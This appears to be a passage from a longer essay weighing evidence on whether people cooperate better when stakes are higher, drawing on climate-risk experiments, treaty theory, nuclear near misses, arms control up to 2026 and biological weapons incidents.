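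In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment on "simulated dangerous climate change". They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without talking to the others. If the fund held at least €120 at the end, all six kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing all of it. Nobody got a contribution back. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a successful group's money paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate.

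Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk. Five groups reached the target when the chance of losing everything was 90%, one did when it was 50%, and none did when it was 10%.

This is weak evidence for the higher-stakes claim, because only the students who faced a 90% risk had a clear financial reason to reach the target. If everyone gave €2 a round, each student went home with €20. If nobody gave anything, each went home with an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. The groups at 10% were therefore right to gamble, and those at 50% had nothing to gain on average from reaching the target. At 90%, half of the groups failed despite the incentive to succeed. Only ten groups faced that risk, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

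Milinski's team kept the stakes the same in all three versions, with students able to lose whatever remained of their €40. As the economist Scott Barrett (2013) points out in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the team changed the expected loss by changing the probability of loss.

In theory, a larger loss should have the same effect as a likelier one. The model in *Solving the collective-risk social dilemma with risky assets* (2014) gives each player some property, worth a, in addition to the usual benefit b from a successful game. Contributing costs c, and if the group falls short, everyone loses both a and b with probability r. Suppose the group will reach its target only if one particular player contributes. That player gains by contributing when

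r(a + b) > c

In Milinski's game, each student had €40 (b) and a fair share was €20 (c). At a risk of 10%, contributing would start to pay if each student also had more than €160 of other property (a) to lose. But larger stakes don't guarantee success. However large a is, someone who expects the others to give nothing has no reason to contribute, since one person's €40 can't fill a €120 fund.

It is less clear whether real players respond to the size of a loss as they do to its probability. The closest thing to a direct test comes from older games with a similar target, in which players generally contributed more when the shared benefit was worth more relative to its cost. The danger also has to be one that contributions can prevent. In *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*, players faced a small chance of a disaster that they could do nothing about, and the threat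 did not make them more cooperative.

### Why talking helps

Barrett thinks half of Milinski's groups failed at the highest risk mainly because the students couldn't communicate. They were in what game theorists call a coordination game, in which nobody gains by doing less than their share if they expect the others to do theirs. Players in that situation mostly need to agree on who does what. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, so the players also need some way to make each other keep the agreement.

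Barrett works out what would happen if Milinski's six players could sign a treaty in which each promises €20. If one pulls out, the other five can cut their combined contribution to €84, which leaves the sixth to supply the missing €36 or face a 90% chance of losing everything. Either way, the sixth player can expect to end up with about €4, instead of the €20 they would have kept by staying in. Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe", since nobody leaves even without a court or police force to enforce the treaty.

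Later experiments mostly support this. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, let players propose a group target and make non-binding pledges about their own contributions. Nine of their ten groups reached a known target of $120. They also describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues. For the first three rounds, a computer made the poor players contribute the maximum and the rich players nothing. Groups that couldn't communicate tended to stay in that pattern. When players could make pledges, the rich players offered to make up the difference, and far more groups succeeded. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication helped cooperative players keep going after a bad start but had no effect on committed free riders.

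### When nobody knows the tipping point

All of this assumes that the players know how much they must contribute to avert disaster. Barrett's theory predicts that cooperation will break down if they don't know this, and that uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be matters much less. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested both predictions in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups cooperated well when they were unsure how large the loss would be, but not when they were unsure where the tipping point was.

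The reason is that a player risks much less by withholding one unit when the required amount is uncertain. If the group needs exactly 150 units and has exactly 150, withdrawing one unit brings on the disaster. Not knowing whether the disaster will cost €10 or €20 doesn't change this, because the player still risks the whole average loss to save one unit. But if the required amount could be anything from 100 to 200, and the group has contributed 200, withdrawing one unit raises the risk of disaster by only one percentage point. Each player may find that worthwhile, and if they all reason this way, the disaster becomes likely or even certain.

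In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) measured how much uncertainty it takes to cause this. They divided 500 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group contributed too few, every member lost €15. The required number of chips averaged 150 in all five versions of the game, but the range of possible values differed.

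The first column of figures in the table, calculated from these rules, shows how much better off each player would be if the group split the cost of complete safety equally than if nobody contributed.

| Chips required | Gain per player from complete safety | Groups that reached safety | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €16.50 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €16.25 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
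| 140 to 160 | €16.00 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €15.75 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €14.00 | None | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the second version still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range widened to 140 to 160, every group was certain to suffer it. The players still had almost as much to gain from cooperating, but each chip reduced the risk by less. With a range of ten, withholding an expensive chip saved €1 and cost the player an average of €1.55 (€1.50 in added risk and €0.05 in lost benefit). With a range of 20, it still saved €1 but cost an average of only €0.80.

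The disaster in this game is an accident in Shah's sense, since all ten players in each group had an interest in preventing it and nobody could profit from it. The groups still failed completely when they were moderately unsure how much they had to contribute to prevent it. A common interest in avoiding a disaster is therefore not enough, because each player may also benefit from leaving the last and most expensive part of the work to someone else.

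The same theory gives larger stakes a useful role. Cooperation can hold as long as the range of uncertainty is no wider than

X/(c − b)

where X is each player's loss in a disaster, c is the cost of an expensive chip and b is what that chip pays back to the player who buys it. With Barrett and Dannenberg's figures this comes to 15.8 chips, which is why they expected the break to fall between the second and third versions. If X were ten times as large, groups should be able to tolerate ten times as much uncertainty. This is probably the best theoretical argument that larger stakes improve cooperation, and it implies that players could have coped with a range of 100 to 200 if each had stood to lose €95. But Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss at €15 throughout, so they did not test this part of the theory.

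Hurlstone and colleagues found that uncertainty about the target harms cooperation less when people play for several rounds. Their players knew only that the target was somewhere between $0 and $240, yet the groups had an average 42% chance of avoiding disaster. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game with the widest range, the chance was close to zero. One possible explanation is that players who meet repeatedly can see what others have given, while players who meet once can rely only on promises. The two games differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Players may also respond to each other more when they don't know how long they have. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020), dice rolls determined when the game ended, and players matched each other's contributions more closely.

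Hurlstone's team then warned some groups halfway through the game. A warning that narrowed the target to between $84 and $156 made no clear difference. One that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 raised average contributions from about $101 to $124, and the average chance of avoiding disaster from 42% to 61%. With ten groups in each version, the increase in contributions was statistically significant in the second half, but the increase in the chance of avoiding disaster was not.

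Even with the better warning, only two groups in ten gave the full $132 that would have made them safe. Most aimed for about $120, which left them with a 50% chance of disaster, although complete safety would have cost each player only $2 more. The players seem to have treated the average estimate as the goal. Governments could easily make the same mistake by basing a safety standard on a best guess.

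Real tipping points are often much less certain than this. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that the polar ice sheets "tipped" in the past when carbon dioxide was between 350 and 550 parts per million. When the range is this wide, a country that cuts its emissions slightly can't expect to make much difference to the outcome. It may still do more to cut its emissions than it would if it knew of no tipping point, and Hurlstone and colleagues count this as one benefit of describing climate change as dangerous.

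### When a larger prize also rewards betrayal

The collective-risk game leaves out rivalry, since no player can take what another loses. In *Golden Balls*, a British television show that ran from 2007 to 2009, two finalists secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, each got half. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. With a larger jackpot, the finalists had more to lose if both stole, but each also had more to gain by stealing from a partner who split.

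Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied 574 finalists who played for an average of about £13,400, and found that 53% chose to split the jackpot. The share was 73% for jackpots of up to £500 and about 45% for larger ones. It hardly changed above £1,500, even though the largest jackpot was more than £100,000. Chance largely determined the size of each pair's jackpot, so the fall probably doesn't reflect differences between the people who played for large and small ones.

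A few hundred pounds, a lot of money to most people, may have felt small on a show where others won tens of thousands. Van den Assem and colleagues call such sums "big peanuts". Contestants apparently judged the stakes by comparing them with other sums they had in mind. In early episodes, before contestants had seen many jackpots on television, doubling the highest jackpot a pair could have played for raised the chance that they would split the actual jackpot by more than 12 percentage points.

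Earlier experiments had mostly found that the amount of money made no difference to cooperation, even when it reached several months' wages. A study of a similar Dutch show found that people cooperated more when they played for more money. *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap* (2016) suggests that study design explains some of the disagreement. Most researchers give different people different stakes, but in its experiments 479 residents of suburban Tokyo and 162 students each played prisoner's dilemmas for several amounts. They cooperated more when the amounts were smaller.

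Stakes have weak effects on generosity too. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019) pools earlier studies of two games in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. Larger sums have almost no effect on the share offered when the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, but they slightly reduce it when the other player has no say.

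Overall, the evidence gives little reason to expect people to cooperate more at higher stakes if the gains from cheating grow at the same rate. How much their interests conflict seems to matter more. *Institutions and cooperation*, a meta-analysis drawing on 2,340 studies with about 230,000 participants, finds more cooperation where interests conflict less. This supports Shah's decision to treat conflicts separately, but weakens his claim as it applies to accidents that arise from rivalry.

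### Treaties that nobody can enforce

States have no government above them to punish cheating, so any treaty between them has to be one its members prefer to keep. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that when many countries share a problem, such a treaty can do little to improve on what the countries would do without one.

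A simple version of his model shows why. Suppose that N identical countries each gain b from every unit of pollution that anyone cuts, and that cutting q units costs a country cq²/2. A country acting only in its own interest cuts b/c units. If k countries sign a treaty and act in their joint interest, each cuts k times as much. If one of them then leaves, it goes back to cutting b/c units, and the remaining members each cut b/c units less because they no longer consider its interests. The country that left saves (k² − 1)b²/(2c) in costs and loses 2(k − 1)b²/c in benefits. The saving exceeds the loss whenever k is above 3, so no treaty with more than three members can last.

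When more countries share the problem, the possible gain from cooperation is larger, but the treaty achieves a smaller share of it. With three countries, the treaty achieves everything that full cooperation could. With ten, it achieves about 12% of the possible gain, and with 100, about 0.1%. The possible gain is some 1,200 times as large with 100 countries as with ten, because more countries benefit from every cut.

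If the stakes for each country (b) are ten times as large, every country cuts ten times as much pollution, with or without a treaty. But the possible gain from full cooperation becomes 100 times as large, and the treaty still achieves the same small share of it. The loss from failing to cooperate therefore grows faster than the cuts in pollution.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The countries are identical, they can't pay each other to join, and the remaining members punish a departure only by cutting less themselves. A country thinking of leaving might not believe a threat to stop cutting altogether, because carrying it out would also hurt the remaining members. Barrett's second model lets countries interact indefinitely, but it still rules out punishments that the countries would later agree to drop. Trade penalties can be stronger, as in the ozone agreement, but Barrett (2008)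 warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that severe ones may not be credible either.

The 1994 theory also assumes that harm increases smoothly with pollution. In his 2013 paper, Barrett instead assumed that disaster strikes suddenly once pollution passes a known tipping point, and found that a treaty among all countries could hold if the disaster was bad enough. When he made the tipping point uncertain, the expected harm became smooth again and the more pessimistic result of the 1994 theory returned. He concluded that fear of a catastrophe with an uncertain tipping point "strengthens the imperative to cooperate without improving the prospects for collective action".

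### From students to governments

Larger stakes should therefore increase cooperation most when everyone loses together, everyone knows what it takes to be safe, and each can see whether the others are contributing. Few global dangers meet all these conditions. Barrett suggests that his model also applies to space debris, where one more collision could set off a cascade, and to fish stocks that die out below a minimum population. In both cases, people know that a tipping point exists but not exactly where it is. Nobody knows how much safety research a powerful AI system needs either, and a developer can hide how little it is doing. Bioweapons programmes are usually meant to be secret.

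These experiments can show how people respond when a researcher changes the rules, but not what they would do to avoid a real catastrophe, because the losses are too small. Barrett and Dannenberg gave every player an extra €20 so that nobody could lose their own money, and no ethics committee would let them threaten anyone with ruin. The use of students is probably a smaller problem. On *Golden Balls*, students were no more or less likely to split than other contestants of similar age and education, although only about 9% of the finalists were students.

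Governments also have options that the players lacked, which should make cooperation easier. They can negotiate for years, send inspectors, pay reluctant countries to join and link one agreement to another. But about 200 very unequal states have to deal with each other, compared with six or ten players who mostly started with the same amount of money. Players also bear the costs and losses themselves, whereas a minister may have left office long before either occurs. The laboratory success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often states will succeed. The effect of an uncertain tipping point is more likely to apply to states, because it follows from the incentives and has appeared in several experiments with different rules.

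## Nuclear and biological weapons: accidents, near misses and war

Governments with nuclear weapons have known since the 1950s that they could lose most of their people, while players in those experiments could lose only a few euros each. The governments' record is therefore probably the best evidence of how people behave when the possible harm comes near Shah's threshold. A contagious biological weapon might be as deadly, but states have hidden much of their work on biological weapons. Both technologies can cause a disaster through war or by mistake, and Shah expects people to do well mainly at preventing mistakes.

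### Whether care is enough

If larger stakes make people more careful, organisations whose mistakes could kill thousands should make very few. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study some dangerous organisations that did seem to make very few mistakes. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls starting the work with Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic controllers and the managers of an electricity grid, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. By Roberts's definition, an organisation qualified if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not.

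*High reliability organizations* (2019) lists several habits that the researchers thought such organisations shared. Leaders put safety first, several independent people or devices can catch the same error, and whoever is closest to a danger has the authority to act. Staff train constantly and study their near misses. La Porte and Paula Consolini also described people who feared "being lulled" into thinking that they had prepared for everything. For higher stakes to make an organisation handle problems better, its people would have to keep looking for mistakes because they know how terrible one would be.

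The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. After the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will have accidents whatever their operators do, and he called these "normal accidents". Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain that he blamed a combination of two properties. In an *interactively complex* system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, a change in one part quickly affects the others. When a system has both properties, small failures can combine and spread before the operators understand what is happening.

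Extra safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complicated. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious. In his theory, knowing the stakes can lead a society to give up a technology but can't make it safe to run.

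Dulac and colleagues, who are engineers, reject both theories. They point out that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. That makes the system loosely coupled, so its safety is consistent with Perrow's theory. But Perrow considered only one remedy, adding back-ups, when engineers can also simplify a system or remove the hazard. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the theory covers very few accidents and defines its terms badly. If analysts can decide that a system was loosely coupled after seeing that it never failed, no safety record could be evidence against the theory.

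The most important criticism for the higher-stakes claim is that an organisation's other goals can conflict with safety. The Berkeley researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without losing much. In a war, speed might matter more than the crew's safety. A nuclear force faces this conflict all the time, because its weapons must always be ready to fire but never go off by mistake.

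### Sagan's test on American nuclear forces

In *The limits of safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American nuclear forces to test the two theories against each other. In the early 1990s these forces' safety record looked extraordinarily good, and they had strict discipline, plenty of money and strong reasons to be careful. If high-reliability theory held for any organisation, it should have held for this one. Sagan searched formerly secret archives and found many dangerous incidents that outsiders had not known about.

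Several near misses happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In one, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong alarm, and pilots who thought war had begun headed for the runway in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove out to stop them.

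A crash in Greenland six years later fits Perrow's theory even better, because the back-up to a warning system could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent. The Air Force worried that the Soviet Union might destroy the early-warning radar at Thule before anyone there could report an attack, so it kept a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs flying over the base to check on the radar. In January 1968 a cabin fire forced the crew to bail out, and the plane crashed a few miles from the radar. The ordinary explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the plane had hit the radar and a bomb had detonated fully, commanders in the United States would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once and detected a nuclear explosion, as they expected to at the start of a Soviet attack.

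In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons why such organisations can't be fully safe. Back-ups in a complex system often share a hidden weakness, so one fault defeats several of them. Tight coupling lets failures spread. The people involved also have "parochial interests" that limit what they learn from accidents. An officer whose unit has nearly caused a disaster may lose a promotion by reporting it in full, and a service may lose a mission. Everyone does have an interest in preventing accidents, as Shah argues, but some people also have an interest in hiding how close they came to one.

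Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. However, the theory doesn't predict how often accidents should happen, and no accidental nuclear explosion has occurred. In a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes that the systems that control nuclear weapons have been very safe and reliable in the past. She thinks that only unusually rigorous engineering will keep them that way, and that this rules out AI. Sagan and Leveson can both be right if individual safeguards failed often but rarely all failed at once.

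### What stopped the near misses

Official documents show how much protection was left in some cases. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, and that bomb went through several of the steps that lead to detonation. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo that stayed secret until 2013. He found that three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had been no help and that one low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. He thought a short circuit during the breakup could plausibly have closed that switch.

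The switch was there for this purpose, so the design worked. But the engineers had intended several barriers, and the break-up of one aircraft got past most of them at once. The American Scholar's *On the Brink* reviews a book that recounts another accident, at Damascus, Arkansas, in 1980. A technician dropped a tool that punctured a missile's fuel tank, and the missile later exploded and threw its warhead out of the silo. The warhead's safety devices held, through either better luck or better engineering than in the earlier accident. A full nuclear detonation in either place would have been one of the worst accidents in history, but it would have killed far less than 1% of humanity unless someone had mistaken it for an attack.

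False warnings of attack could have led to a much larger disaster. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981), the US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the warning to test data that had entered the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

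The following June, a computer chip costing less than a dollar failed and replaced zeros with twos in messages that gave the number of incoming missiles. Some bomber crews started their engines. The screens at different headquarters didn't match, and the sensors again showed nothing. Three days later it happened again. Safeguards designed into the system stopped all of these alarms, because the sensors were independent of the faulty computers and officers had a procedure for comparing them. But the messages had lacked a routine error check that commercial systems already used. The military added one and moved its testing to a separate site. In a Senate report, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 occasions in 18 months when officers had to confer about whether a warning might be a real attack.

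A Soviet case depended more on one person's judgement. On the night of 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that a real attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles and that he didn't trust the new system. Ground radars had detected nothing, but they couldn't have detected missiles until several minutes later. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. This account comes mostly from the memories of Petrov and a retired general, so it is less certain than the American ones. Petrov didn't control any missiles, and his superiors could have dismissed the warning themselves. He suspected that a colleague with more conventional military training would have reported the attack as real.

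### Whether near misses teach caution

An organisation can treat a near miss as a warning that it nearly failed or as evidence that its safeguards work. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested which lesson people draw. Students and NASA staff read about a manager whose spacecraft mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck, with the manager making the same decisions in each version. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission had failed.

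In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather that might damage it. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through similar conditions by luck were more willing to take the risk. They estimated the same probability of failure as the others, but it apparently felt less dangerous to them.

This is evidence against the hope that many close calls will make people careful. But Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in a 2012 paper that the effect depends on how a near miss is described. People became less inclined to buy insurance when a description of a past hurricane emphasised that a house had escaped damage, but more inclined when it included signs of how nearly the damage had happened. Later work by the same group on NASA projects suggests that people notice near misses more readily when leaders stress how important a project is.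 This gives some direct support to the claim that humanity handles higher-stakes problems better, although running a spacecraft project is very different from avoiding nuclear war.

The United States learned from its nuclear accidents, but slowly. The Goldsboro crash showed the danger of flying nuclear weapons on routine airborne alert in 1961, but the flights ended only after two more crashes. The United States kept fewer weapons in the air after the first, in Spain, and stopped the flights straight after the second, at Thule, two years later. Secrecy makes learning harder still. Most people outside the Soviet military could learn nothing from Petrov's false alarm until the 1990s.

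### Treaties, inspections and states that gave up the bomb

Optimists can argue that more than luck has limited the danger from nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. One likely reason is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and the five states that had tested them before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), the treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia.

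The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2026 the total had fallen to an estimated 12,187, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also let each side inspect the other's bases.

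Perhaps the best evidence that humanity handles higher-stakes problems better is how the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes how, for decades, they kept nuclear arms control separate from their other disputes because the weapons were uniquely destructive. They never managed this completely, and the US Senate refused to ratify SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the two governments still agreed to count each other's missiles while they were fighting each other's allies around the world.

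That arrangement has now largely broken down. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine before it would resume. China stopped its nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 because of arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits. A few days later, Wolf (2026) reported for Fox News that Russia would observe them as long as the United States did.

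Nothing legally binding has replaced the treaty. The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they gave no date for it and announced no negotiations on cutting arsenals. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, writes in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a similar statement in 2022 that went further on disarmament. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister told the state news agency that the summit might be a starting point but that there was no basis for expecting talks soon,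 according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

Smaller steps are still possible. Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reports an American proposal for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cites a Hong Kong newspaper's report that the three countries were discussing limits on AI in their nuclear arsenals.

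The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but its review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Chatham House, in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), mainly blames the conflict over Iran. The United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it after American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five recognised nuclear powers, despite many disagreements, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons.

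SIPRI expects the long fall in warhead numbers to reverse in the coming years. China has about 620 warheads and is adding more faster than any other country. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the American and Russian deployed arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded their existing missiles and bombers to the maximum, though it considers this highly unlikely. It notes that Russia made no large-scale move above the New START limits in the years after suspending the treaty, so some restraint can continue without inspections.

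A nuclear war would have been about as destructive in 2026 as in 2011, when New START took effect, but relations between the governments had changed. If higher stakes were enough to produce cooperation, cooperation should not have depended so heavily on the war in Ukraine and the status of Taiwan. The optimists could reply that leaders feel the stakes most in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. But this means the stakes don't have much effect until a crisis frightens leaders, and such a crisis is itself dangerous.

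### Leaks, letters and secret germ programmes

Biological accidents have killed more people than nuclear weapons accidents. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of more than a million people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues, who investigated after the Soviet Union collapsed, found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), reports at least 66 deaths and estimates that less than a gram of spores escaped.

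The wind carried the spores away from most of the city. Otherwise, the toll could easily have been higher. But anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so this leak would not have become a global disaster in any wind. That may be part of the unknown barrier that Shah suspected. It can't protect against every leak, because Soviet scientists also worked on smallpox and plague, which do spread between people.

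The influenza of 1977 is more worrying. An H1N1 virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. It was almost identical to strains from around 1950, although 27 years of natural circulation would have changed it a great deal, so someone had probably kept it in a freezer. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall, in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), consider a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial that went wrong and a deliberate release. They find the vaccine trial plausible and a biological weapon unlikely. An often repeated estimate, for which the evidence is thin, is 700,000 deaths, or about 0.02% of the people then alive.

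If the usual account of 1977 is right, people had already started the kind of pandemic that Shah said would shake his confidence in the barrier. The disease was mild, and most people over about 25 had some immunity because they had been exposed to similar viruses as children. Both of these were luck, and a different virus from the same freezer might have killed far more people.

Sverdlovsk and the 1977 flu were accidents, but the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, were an attack. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent them and that the anthrax came from the laboratory. Ivins killed himself before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from.

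Governments' record is also mixed. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or keeping such weapons, took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union was one of the three countries responsible for looking after the treaty, but at about the same time it secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to it in 1992. Soviet officials had suspected that the Americans were cheating too, and this fear of a rival helped persuade them to break the treaty.

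The convention still has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats. The convention's support unit has four staff, after members agreed in 2022 to add one. Its mandate runs to 2027. It organises meetings and collects the reports that members have promised to send, though many don't send them. The equivalent body for chemical weapons has several hundred staff and can inspect factories. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Russia complained in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

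Governments have put much stronger safeguards on chemical weapons than on biological ones, even though chemical weapons are less dangerous because they can't start a pandemic. This is a serious problem for the claim that humanity handles higher-stakes problems better. Part of the explanation is that inspectors can find chemical weapons more easily, because an arsenal needs large quantities, whereas a small laboratory can grow a germ from a tiny sample. In the effort model, this means that preventing the larger danger takes more effort.

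### Whether nuclear weapons prevent war

Shah excluded conflicts from his claim, but many people believe nuclear weapons have prevented war between their owners by making it too terrible to start. Robert Rauchhaus tested this in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), using records of disputes between pairs of states from 1885 to 2000. He found that two states with nuclear weapons were much less likely than other pairs to go to war with each other, though more likely to get into smaller clashes. War was more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons.

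In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the data and pointed out that Rauchhaus's estimates implied that war between two nuclear states was about 2.7 million times less likely than it would otherwise be. This implausibly large effect came from a statistical problem called separation. No pair of nuclear states in the data had gone to war, and a standard model fits such data best by treating war between them as impossible. The estimate then heads towards infinity, and the value at which the calculation stops means very little.

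Using a method that handles this problem, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states did not differ significantly from other pairs in how often they fought wars or had smaller clashes. Nuclear states did get into more low-level conflicts with non-nuclear states, apparently because their interests expanded once they had the bomb. These results don't show that nuclear weapons fail to prevent war, because even a large effect would be hard to detect when war between any two states in a given year is rare and few pairs consist of two nuclear states.

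India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. In May 2025, according to SIPRI, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, but both governments took steps to avoid escalation. The higher stakes seem to have limited the fighting but not prevented it.

### When a false alarm could start a war

Shah's distinction between accidents and conflicts works well for a bomb that falls out of an aircraft. No government wants that, and Cold War rivals cooperated on such accidents much as Shah would predict. The United States put coded locks on many of its weapons and let the Soviet Union know how they worked, because it was safer if both sides had them. In 1971 the two countries agreed to tell each other about any accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion.

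A false alarm is harder to classify. Suppose that warning systems produce λ serious false alarms a year and that the world spends a share c of its time in a crisis. If leaders would launch in response to a fraction p of the alarms in calm times and a larger fraction q in a crisis, the expected number of accidental wars a year is

λ × [(1 − c)p + cq]

The true values are unknown, but an example shows how much of the risk could come from crises. Suppose there is one serious false alarm a year and the two sides are in a crisis 2% of the time. If leaders would launch on one alarm in 100,000 in calm times and one in 100 in a crisis, the risk of a mistaken launch is about 0.02% a year, and 95% of it comes from crises. Better computers can reduce the rate of false alarms (λ). But the share of time spent in crisis (c) and the chance of launching on an alarm during one (q) depend on the conflict between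 the two sides, including how hostile they are and how quickly each thinks it must fire.

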